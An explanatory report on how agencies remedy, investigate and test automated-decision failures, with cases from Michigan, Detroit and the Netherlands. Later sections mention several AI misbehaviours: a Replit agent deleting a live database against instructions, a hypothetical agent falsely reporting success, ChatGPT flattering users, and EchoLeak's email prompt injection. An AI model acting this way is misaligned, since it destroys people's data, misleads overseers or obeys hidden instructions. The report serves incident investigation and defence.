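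Claimants had sued in 2015 over the seizure of their property without a hearing, and the case continued after the refunds. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of the case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in October 2022. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, 2024).

Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people share the settlement and that it refunds more than the agency took. The average is about $6,700 per person before any legal fees.

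By the agency's account, though, the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The settlement covered only those who had to pay, or whose tax refunds the state intercepted, without a chance to give their side (Michigan Public, 2023). They also had to send in one form by 5 April 2023 and another by 14 April, according to State of Michigan's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023).

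In a separate agreement announced in February 2017, the agency promised to keep delaying collection while a person's fraud appeal was pending (State of Michigan, 2017). This protects only people who appeal, and few people did.

### What a notice should contain

The Virginia template has a sensible checklist for letters to the people affected. Each letter should explain in plain language what happened, what personal information it involved and what the agency is doing about it. It should also explain the person's rights, any steps they can take to protect themselves, and whom to contact.

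The model letter that goes with it suits leaked data better than a wrong decision. The rights it lists are to see one's information, to ask for corrections and to complain to the attorney general. It has no line for the decision itself, the money owed or the right to appeal. For the double-counted wages, a better letter might read:

> We refused your claim (case 4471) on 9 March. This was our mistake. An automated system counted your wages twice, and nobody here checked the result. We have approved your claim and will pay you $840 by 2 April. We have also told the housing office that the refusal was wrong. You do not need to do anything. If you think the amount is too low, or the refusal cost you money in other ways, call the number below.

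The agency will seldom know this much within Virginia's 48-hour limit for telling people. It can send a short first letter to all 6,000 people the faulty version refused, saying that staff are rechecking the decision and have paused any collection. About 5,100 of them will later learn that the refusal was correct, and some will be upset at having their hopes raised. But if the agency waits until it has sorted the cases, the 900 people wrongly refused may borrow money or miss a deadline to appeal.

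The letter should state the AI's role because a person can't dispute a reason they don't know about. A claimant who learns that a system misread her wages can find the right payslip. She can also show the letter to a landlord or a court, and a neighbour who received the same refusal will know what to ask. If officials worry that this sounds like blaming the computer, they can also describe what staff did, as the letter above does.

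Disclosure matters even more in criminal cases. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that facial recognition software suggested the suspect has no reason to ask how many other faces it returned as possible matches.

### Detroit's audit of past face searches

In June 2024, Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. The city council approved a payment of $300,000, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. Under the new rules, according to the ACLU of Michigan, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They also may not hold a lineup based on a search unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

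The rule on lineups addresses the risk that a witness will seem to confirm a face recognition match while adding little evidence. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who then looks through a set of photographs is likely to choose the same person. BridgeDetroit reports that the person who picked out Williams's photograph was a shop employee who had not been present at the theft and was working from the security video.

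Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

According to the ACLU's summary (2024), the settlement also required police to audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a face match, or a face match and a lineup, they had to inform the prosecutor. Defining the affected group by use of the tool is much better than waiting for complaints, since only three people are known to have sued.

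The audit does not cover arrests made without a warrant, and the duty to inform covers only the prosecutor, who may then pass the information to the defence. Someone who pleaded guilty in 2019 and no longer has a lawyer might never find out.

The police have not published the audit's results, so the public can't tell how many bad warrants it found, if any. In spring 2026 a spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings. The department also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, so it is hard to see how the auditors could be sure they had found every case.

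The police do report how often they search. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) lists 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, and the department told BridgeDetroit there were nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The drop should mean fewer new mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone arrested on a bad match before the rules changed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

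The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications staff examined, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also selected whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. A list of everyone the model had flagged would therefore have missed many of the victims.

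Much of the damage came from how officials then reclaimed the money. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance. Someone who had received €12,000 and could not prove her own €500 contribution might owe all of it. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary payment plan. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

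The state asked parents to come forward and promised at least €30,000 to each one it recognised as a victim. About 69,500 had applied when the scheme closed to new applicants at the end of 2023, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications service. Each application went through a quick first check and then a full assessment.

The results are in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to the lower house of parliament in March.

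| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Parents whom the first check rejected and the full assessment recognised | 14,805 |
| Average award after the full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Share of recognised parents who received exactly €30,000 | about 60% |
| Court orders to decide a case by a set date | 17,937 |
| Orders on which the recovery office missed the date | 14,083 |
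| Staff of the recovery office, January 2021 and January 2025 | 420 and 2,320 |
| Total cost to the end of 2025 | about €6.9 billion |
| Expected maximum for the whole operation | €11.6 billion |

The scheme has so far cost about €158,000 for each recognised parent, nearly four times the average award. This covers debt relief, further damages, support for families and administration, as well as the awards.

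The first check turned away about a third of the parents whom the office later recognised as victims, but some of those rejections may have been right. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received victim status. Those parents would have received at least €30,000 each, or at least €600 million in total. Senior officials and politicians had reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The finance ministry did not expressly deny the figure, but replied that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

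In 2026 the operation moved on to losses that the standard award did not cover, such as lost income. By March, nearly 20,000 parents had applied for this additional compensation, and the state had settled 3,300 claims. Parents can use a government website, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that four in five choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long. Many probably do so because they would rather talk to a person than use a website run by the ministry that wronged them.

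The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 for that date to remain feasible. In October the government told parliament that the date was under pressure, partly because of the backlog of objections (1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)).

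Effects in other agencies' records have been harder to undo. Courts had taken children from some of the affected families. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), the authorities had promised to re-examine the files on all these removals, but in September 2026 they were not doing so for the time being.

### Automatic correction or applications

Michigan's 2017 review corrected cases without waiting for people to ask, and Australia made most of its Robodebt refunds the same way. The Dutch scheme and the *Bauserman* settlement required people to come forward.

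| | Automatic correction | Application scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start as soon as staff have the list | Waits for applicants, then for assessors |
| Cost | Rechecking many decisions that were right | Assessors, lawyers, objections and late-payment penalties |
| Likely errors | Gaps in the records, and losses that the records don't show | People who never apply, and applicants whom the fault did not harm |
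| Burden | Mostly on the agency | Mostly on the people affected |

That burden can be heavy. The Dutch recovery office's files run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand, and in 2025 the office took an average of 91 days to prepare one for release. Of the parents surveyed about the objection procedure, 41% gave it a failing mark, compared with 12% for the full assessment.

It usually works best to pay some compensation automatically and have people apply for the rest. The agency's records show what it took or withheld, so it can repay that sum with interest and cancel the penalty without asking anyone to fill in a form. It can't tell from the records whether someone lost a flat or sold a car, so people have to apply for compensation for those losses.

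For small losses, a flat payment often costs less than working out the exact amount. If assessing a hardship claim takes a caseworker four hours at $60 an hour, the agency spends $240 before it pays anything, and sending everyone on the list $200 would be cheaper. The Dutch minimum was too large. Recognised parents received at least €30,000 whether they had lost €500 or €25,000, so far too much depended on the decision about who counted as a victim. Payments in bands, tied to the amount the state wrongly reclaimed, would have reduced both the incentive to apply and the cost of a mistake. In January 2025 an advisory commission recommended standard amounts for the additional losses to speed up the payments (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

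### Immunity, time limits and fear of admitting fault

A government often can't be sued for damages unless the law specifically allows it. The Michigan claimants spent seven years in court before the state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The settlement came within months. SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports that the legislature still had to approve the money.

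Time limits shut out people who had done nothing wrong. In 2019 the same court held that the claimants' six-month limit ran from the day the state took their money. The lawsuit could continue, but anyone who had waited longer could not claim. At the final hearing the judge praised the lawyers for winning full compensation or better for everyone they could represent, "given the limitations set forth" by the Supreme Court (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). Six months is very short when the fault is inside a computer system and the victim has only a letter. An agency that discovers such a fault can agree not to rely on the time limit, where the law permits, or at least to count it from the day the victim receives the agency's notice of the fault.

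Lawyers may also advise an agency to send no letter, in case a court treats it as an admission of fault. The risk is real but easy to exaggerate. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. Virginia's model letter includes an apology. Where the law offers less protection, a letter can still give the facts and the correction without discussing legal blame.

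The better argument for acting early is that an agency can correct a decision without settling liability. To correct a refusal, a caseworker needs to know only whether the person qualified. Liability also depends on who was at fault, what the contract with the vendor provides and which losses the law recognises, and courts can take years over each. Michigan was refunding penalties in 2017, while members of the class action waited until 2024 for their money. In a judgment published only on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to one victim's children (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

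Early correction risks paying the wrong people, as the Dutch figures suggest. The risk is much smaller if the agency first returns what its own records show it took, and examines each case before making larger awards. It shouldn't ask anyone to give up the right to sue in exchange for getting their own money back, but it can reasonably ask them to give up the rest of their claim in a settlement for further losses.

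## Finding out why the system failed

An agency can refund people before it knows why the system failed, but if it restarts the system without finding the cause, the same failure may soon happen again. Investigators usually begin by building a timeline. They then reproduce the failure, identify the component that caused it and ask why earlier checks missed it.

The timeline should record when each event happened and when anyone at the agency learned of it. It should start well before the first complaint. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute at NIST's May workshop, listed data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident as points where things can go wrong. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need organisational records, such as approvals, design changes and documented safeguards,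 as well as technical ones. Without organisational records, the timeline may show that the software changed on 3 March but not who accepted the change or whether anyone objected.

### One wrongful refusal, layer by layer

In the invented benefits example, the system counted some people's wages twice after a vendor's update on 3 March. One claimant earned $1,150 that month, below the $2,000 income limit. Her employer had sent a wage record and later a corrected copy, and both stayed in her file. On 9 March the system added them together, got $2,300 and refused her claim.

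Investigators first run the saved copy of her file through the version of the system in use that day. If they don't get $2,300 again, they have the wrong file or the wrong version. Once they get $2,300, they change one thing at a time.

| | One wage record on file | Two wage records on file |
|---|---|---|
| Version before the update | $1,150, approved | $1,150, approved |
| Version after the update | $1,150, approved | $2,300, refused |

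The refusal occurred only when the second record and the update were both present. An investigator who tested only the earlier version would have blamed the vendor, and one who only tested deleting a record would have blamed the employer.

The software also isn't the whole explanation, because the refusal still had to get past the agency's own safeguards.

| Layer | What investigators find | Would a change here alone have prevented the refusal? |
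|---|---|---|
| Data | The original and corrected wage records are both on file | Yes |
| Model or software | The update stopped removing duplicates | Yes |
| Threshold | Staff recheck refusals only if income is within 10% of the limit, and hers appeared to be 15% over | Probably |
| Interface | The caseworker's screen shows total income but not the records behind it | Only if the caseworker looked |
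| Human review | One caseworker had 120 refusals to approve that day | Perhaps |
| Policy | The agency does not ask claimants to confirm their income before it refuses them | Probably |
| Law | The agency may refuse first and hear the claimant on appeal | Perhaps |

The caseworker had 120 refusals a day to check, which would take ten hours at five minutes each, so the caseworker approved the list without opening the files. If the final report names the update as the "root cause", the vendor will fix the update, but the caseworker will still have 120 refusals a day. Asking claimants to confirm their income would slow down every refusal, but it would catch a misread payslip or another person's wages in the file.

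If investigators list seven causes, there is a risk that nobody will feel responsible for any of them. Investigators can reduce that risk by estimating how many of the 900 wrong refusals each fix would have prevented, and by naming someone to deal with each cause that mattered.

Causes also combine in real systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation of the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several training changes that "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem together.

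The investigation should also establish why earlier checks missed the fault. Suppose the agency tested the system on 500 old cases before launch, but none had a corrected wage record, and the vendor did not have to announce updates. Nobody reran the test on 3 March, and the system would have passed if they had. The agency needs to add cases with corrected wage records to the test and require the vendor to announce updates so that it can rerun the test each time.

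### How inspectors traced the faults in OxRec

The Dutch probation service, made up of three organisations, advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. Since 2018 it has used OxRec, a formula developed at the University of Oxford that estimates a person's chance of reoffending from 13 facts about them. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate investigated the tool in 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

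By comparing the service's program code with the published formula, the inspectors found three faults:

- The software applied the prisoners' formula to people who were not in detention, and the other formula to prisoners.
- It counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
- In the formula for general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk for people with those problems look too low.

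The version history, code and design documents showed that all three dated from the launch in 2018. The first fault also hid the second.

| Person | Correct formula | Formula the software used | Formula after repairing only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Non-prisoners' | Prisoners' (wrong) | Non-prisoners' |
| Detained for under six months | Prisoners' | Prisoners' (right by accident) | Non-prisoners' (wrong) |
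| Detained for six months or more | Prisoners' | Non-prisoners' (wrong) | Prisoners' |

Fixing only the swap would therefore have introduced a new error for people with short detentions. The justice ministry reported in its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that the service fixed the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other adjustments. The ministry did not specify whether these included the six-month rule.

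To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, and scored each one with both the published formula and the service's version.

| Risk category from the service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

In the simulation, OxRec put 21% of combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending. A combination that almost never occurs had the same weight as one that staff see every day, so the result doesn't show that OxRec misclassified 21% of people, or about 9,000 a year. The figure also includes the effect of the service's decision to leave out two of the original characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness, so it doesn't measure the coding faults alone.

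"Correct" here means only that the category matched the published formula, which may predict reoffending poorly. Its weights came from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When the developer tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, its ability to tell reoffenders from others fell from 0.75 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

That test took place before the launch, so it could not reveal a mistake in the service's own software. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to catch the faults, did not regularly revalidate the tool and had not made any one person or body responsible for it. Working out a few cases by hand would probably have exposed the problem, since the calculated chance was never exactly right.

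Human review was unlikely to catch it either. Staff could not see the weights, and a training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, though nobody can tell how many would have agreed without it.

The inspectors did not study how the scores affected the service's advice. The ministry considers this impossible to establish, because nobody can reconstruct a probation officer's judgement afterwards. That is true, but the service could still recalculate the scores and list everyone whose category changes, if it has kept the answers. It probably has, since the inspectors noted that it could have retrained the tool on data collected since 2018. A person wrongly rated high-risk could then at least ask a lawyer whether the rating had mattered.

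The inspectors told the service's management about their first findings in July 2025, but the service did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a parliamentary question and answer, the state secretary explained that staff needed new working arrangements first. A fallback process prepared in advance might have prevented much of the seven-month delay.

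The service had also argued that OxRec was not AI, because it does not keep learning. The inspectors disagreed and consider it high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case to explore the boundary between traditional statistics and AI.

### Why one rerun proves little for a chatbot or agent

Rerunning a fixed formula such as OxRec once on the same data shows what the software does, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot gives a claimant the wrong filing deadline, and an engineer suspects an outdated leaflet among the documents it draws on. The engineer removes the leaflet, asks the question once and gets the right answer. This is weak evidence that the leaflet caused the error, because a chatbot that is only occasionally wrong would probably have answered correctly with the leaflet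 still there.

Staff should ask the question many times with the leaflet and many times without it. Say 12 of 200 answers are wrong with the leaflet and 2 of 200 without it. The estimated failure rate with the leaflet is 6%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 1% of the time, so the leaflet is very likely a cause. It can't be the only cause, because two answers were wrong without it.

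Running one wording of a question 200 times measures the failure rate for that wording only. It is better to word the question 20 ways and run each version ten times. If most of the errors come from two of the wordings, the true rate is less certain than 200 runs would suggest. Staff should also vary the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Reusing the original seed may help them reproduce a particular failure, but 200 runs with the same seed may amount to a single run.

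Agents, which carry out tasks by acting in other systems, are harder to rerun because the first run has already changed the files. To find the step where a task went wrong, staff need a copy of the case system that they can restore before each attempt.

Suppose an AI agent was meant to move a claimant from one benefit to another in 20 steps, but it closed the old claim and never opened the new one. When staff rerun the task 50 times from the beginning, it fails five times. It also fails five times in 50 when they start from the saved state after step 11, but 40 times in 50 when they start from the state after step 12. Something at step 12 made the failure likely, so investigators should examine what the agent read and did there. If the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model, reruns will show only how its replacement behaves, and investigators will have to rely on the logs.

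### Causes and records for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the immediate error. The last column applies the three classes to the failed benefit transfer.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The code does not pass error messages back to the model |
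| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The database for new claims is offline |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | The agent overlooks the missing confirmation and reports success |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe the agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. The classes leave out causes such as an overloaded reviewer or a bad law, so an agency still needs the wider list of layers.

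Investigators can test for these causes only if someone has kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from the more sensitive material that developers and deployers should hold for investigators.

| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Every input and output of the model and the other components, including its written reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
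| System documentation and access | Exact version, public documentation, and non-sensitive settings such as the random seed | Training details, a change log for each version, and secure access to rerun the version involved |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

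Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, to limit storage costs and protect privacy, and extending that period when an investigation needs more time or the agent does riskier work. Some AI companies let approved customers opt out of storage. An agency that opts out for privacy reasons must keep its own logs so that it can investigate failures.

The model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so investigators should check it carefully. For example, if the agent wrote that it closed a claim as a duplicate, they should remove the apparent duplicate and run the task again.

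Turri suggested learning from how other industries document incidents. Aviation reports cover the journey from loading to disembarkation, and cybersecurity gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier. Turri also proposed linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems and creating a mandatory repository under federal oversight. These proposals come without data on how well they would work for AI, but an agency could easily link its reports to a register by putting the system's inventory number on each one.

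### Internal or independent investigators

An agency's own staff can start investigating immediately and know where the records are, but they may be investigating a system that they or their managers approved. In 2020 a professor, Gijs van Dijck, warned that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service decided there was no discrimination but, according to the inspectors, took no steps to measure it. Outsiders who later read the code also found faults unrelated to his warning.

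Independent investigation also has drawbacks. The OxRec inquiry took ten months, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. It makes sense for internal staff to look for a provisional cause within days, so that the agency can contain the fault. It also makes sense for outsiders to investigate the most serious incidents and any in which senior officials would otherwise be judging their own decisions. In the Robodebt case, it took a royal commission to establish what officials had known.

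The outsiders should also check the repair. The probation service is running OxRec's improvement programme itself, although the inspectors asked it to report on progress every six months.

Investigators also depend on staff telling them what went wrong. Hospital guidance recommends anonymous reporting for clinicians, and Turri proposed extending it to engineers and whistleblowers. This works less well in a small office, where colleagues can guess who made a report. A stronger objection is that government officials exercise power over people who are entitled to know who made a decision and why.

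An agency can answer much of that objection by separating the two inquiries. The caseworker with 120 refusals to approve should be able to tell investigators that nobody opened the files, without that becoming evidence in a disciplinary case. The final report can still name the manager who set the workload, because that was an official decision and ordinary records show who made it. Anyone who hid a warning or altered a log should face a separate disciplinary process. Some staff will still keep quiet because they fear for their managers, but an investigation that could never name a senior official would deserve little public trust.

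### When the vendor refuses access

The OxRec inspectors could compare 0.512 with 0.571 because the developer had published the formula. If the formula had been a commercial secret, they would have had nothing to compare the wrong number with.

If a vendor won't let the agency inspect its system, the agency can still test it from outside. In the wage example, staff could submit pairs of invented claims that are identical except that one includes a corrected wage record. If the system refuses only the claims with the corrected record, staff know enough to hold similar refusals and recheck old ones. They still won't know which part of the software is at fault or whether the vendor's repair will work in other circumstances.

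Public information can leave the cause of a failure unclear. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an email containing hidden instructions extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the defences had failed to filter the email, but not whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and the change history to judge whether the fix was adequate.

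A vendor may have a fair reason to protect its code or other customers' data. Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access on the vendor's premises or through a special connection, so that investigators can examine the system without taking a copy. If the vendor refuses even this, the agency has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Investigators should then record the cause as unknown, and the official responsible should keep the affected function switched off unless outside tests give good evidence that it is safe. The vendor's assurance is not enough, because the next claimant could be harmed if the repair didn't work.

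## Changing tests and monitoring after an incident

After a repair, the same fault can return with the next update or appear in a slightly different form that the repair doesn't cover. Rao and colleagues want findings from live systems to feed back into design and into testing before deployment. An agency should respond to each finding with a regression test, a wider test of similar cases, a new or tighter monitor, and a revised impact assessment.

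### One fault, four changes

In a hypothetical benefit program, people qualify if they earn less than $2,000 a month, averaged over three months. A casual worker earns $2,700 in March, nothing in April and $2,400 in May, an average of $1,700. The benefits model treats April as missing data and averages the other two months. It gets $2,550 and refuses her claim.

A regression test is a stored test, often built from a past failure, that staff rerun before they release any change. The test for this incident contains the three monthly figures, under an invented name, and the correct result, which is an average of $1,700 and an approval. Staff should run it on the faulty version first. If that version passes, the test can't detect the fault. The test should check the average as well as the decision, since a bad repair might calculate $1,950 and still approve the claim. A caseworker should work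 out the correct result by hand from the rules, because a result copied from the repaired software would preserve any mistake in the repair.

A vendor could pass that test with a repair that handles one empty month but fails on two, so the wider test varies the pattern of empty months.

| Pay in the three months | Correct average | Correct decision | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,700, $0, $2,400 | $1,700 | Approve | $2,550, refuse |
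| $0, $0, $5,700 | $1,900 | Approve | $5,700, refuse |
| $0, $0, $0 | $0 | Approve | No result |
| $3,600, $0, $3,000 | $2,200 | Refuse | $3,300, refuse |
| $2,700, payslip missing, $2,400 | Unknown | Ask the claimant | $2,550, refuse |

The test case with a claimant who averages $2,200 catches a repair that approves everyone with an empty month. The case with a missing payslip catches a repair that turns every blank into a zero, which could approve someone who earned well that month. Staff can generate a few hundred more cases by changing the amounts, the order of the months and how often people are paid. They should also run the tests on any other system that uses the same income calculation, such as one for housing support.

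Tests cover only patterns someone has thought of, so the agency also needs to monitor live decisions. A sensible measure here is the weekly number of refusals among claimants who had at least one month without pay.

The original impact assessment probably assumed steady earnings. The revised one should estimate how many claimants have irregular pay, who they are (seasonal and agency workers, for example) and how a wrong refusal harms them. The official who accepted the system's risk must then decide whether to accept it again after seeing those figures. Staff are likely to skip this step because the software runs without it. But the revision might lead the agency to change its policy, for instance by asking every claimant about an empty month before refusing.

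### Replaying the incident through a new monitor

Before relying on the monitor, staff can run it on the incident's stored data, week by week, to see when it would have raised an alarm. In a hypothetical case, a fault begins on Monday 1 June and staff discover it on 20 July, after a run of successful appeals. The agency decides 5,000 claims a week and normally refuses 1,000. About 500 of the 5,000 claimants have an empty month, and the agency normally refuses 100 of them. The fault adds about 25 wrong refusals a week, or 175 over the seven weeks.

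In the first three weeks of the fault, the agency refused 121, 124 and then 131 claimants who had an empty month. The table compares three possible alarms. Each alarm's limit is two or three standard deviations above the usual count, as for audit samples.

| What the monitor counts | Alarm limit | First alarm in the replay | Wrong refusals by then | False alarms in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
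| All refusals | 1,085 (three) | None by 20 July | 175 | 0 |
| Refusals after an empty month | 127 (three) | 21 June | 75 | 0 |
| Refusals after an empty month | 118 (two) | 7 June | 25 | 2 |

Monitoring the count of all refusals would not have revealed the fault. The limit of 118 looks best because it would have prevented 150 of the 175 wrong refusals, with two false alarms a year.

Replaying an incident can make a new monitor look better than it is. Staff designed the monitor knowing what had gone wrong, so it will probably detect that fault. They should also replay other past incidents and some artificial faults. The replays must use only information that was available at the time. If a replay uses a July appeal to mark a June refusal as wrong, the alarm will appear to sound before anyone could have known about the error.

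How soon a limit catches this fault also depends on chance. With ordinary variation from week to week, the limit of 127 would catch it in about 44% of weeks and the limit of 118 in about 78%. The average waits for detection are therefore 2.3 weeks and 1.3 weeks, a smaller difference than in the single replay.

### What counts as evidence that the repair worked

The stored tests can't show how often the repaired system still fails on real claims. To find out, caseworkers need to decide a random sample of new cases by hand and compare their decisions with the system's.

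If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Fresh cases with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could remain in 20,000 decisions a month | Staff time at half an hour a case |
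|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 1,500 hours |

Even one failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Staff should fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they can keep adding cases until the figure looks good.

Here "failure" must mean only the fault being repaired. If the system also makes ordinary errors in 2% of cases, only about one in 400 runs of 300 cases would be free of errors. Staff can compare those ordinary errors with the baseline as usual.

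As with audits, staff need to sample the affected group separately. Only about 30 of 300 random claims would include an empty month, and finding no errors in those 30 would show only that the group's error rate is below 10%. All 300 claims should therefore come from the affected group.

Cases that the vendor used to make the repair can't count towards the 300. Suppose the vendor had 60 complaint files, all with one empty month, and adjusted the software until all 60 came out right. The formula would put the failure rate below 5%, but the vendor would have kept adjusting until the 60 passed, whatever the true rate was. A repair that fails on every claimant with two empty months could still pass all 60. The same problem arises if a fresh sample reveals a failure and the vendor uses it to repair the software again. Staff should then add that sample to the regression tests and draw a new one.

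A reasonable set of conditions for returning the system to service would be:

- Investigators have found the cause, or the affected function stays off.
- The new version passes the regression test and the wider test.
- A fresh sample meets a failure limit that a senior official set beforehand.
- The new monitor is running, and a named person receives its alarms.
- The official responsible has signed the revised impact assessment.
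- Staff have listed the people affected and suspended any collection from them.
- The fallback process is still available.

The official who approves the system's return to service should not be the one who managed the repair, because someone who has spent six weeks on a repair will want it to be finished.

### Restoring the service in stages

A system that meets all these conditions may still fail in up to 1% of cases, so it makes sense to bring it back gradually. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 shows one way to do this. In this state-approved private service, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th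 patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

If the reviewers found no errors among the first 100 patients, that would support a failure rate below 3%. Finding none among all 500 would support a rate below 0.6%. A limit of 3% would be too high for a dangerous drug, but this system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

Reviewing decisions afterwards suits a skin cream better than a benefit refusal, because a refused claimant may miss the rent before a reviewer opens the file. For the benefits model, the stages might look like this:

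| Stage | What the system does for claimants with an empty month | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records an answer that nobody uses, while caseworkers decide | 300 claims without the fault, in less than a week |
| 2 | Issues approvals, while a caseworker checks every refusal before the letter goes out | 300 refusals without the fault, in about three weeks |
| 3 | Issues all decisions, while caseworkers check 25 refusals a week | The owner reviews the sample size after three months |

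The claims in the first stage can also serve as the fresh sample. If the fault appears even once, the agency moves the system back a stage. The second stage takes about 50 staff hours a week, a little more than one full-time job, so an agency can hardly cite expense as a reason to skip it. A greater risk is that a manager under pressure to clear a backlog will move to the third stage early. The agency can guard against that by writing down the conditions for moving on before the system restarts.

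### Turning recorded incidents into tests

An agency can also improve its tests by learning from failures elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public records of failures and security flaws in AI agents so that testers can see what their tests leave out. Searches of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, produced 602 candidates, or 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check was not independent.

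They then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 tests in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent. The tests covered only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, the parts of a system where problems can enter. An attacker triggered the failure in every test, but 92 failures in the registry involved no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although users had repeatedly told it not to change anything. An agency could turn this incident into a test by giving its own agent a copy of the case system, ordering a freeze and checking whether any record changes.

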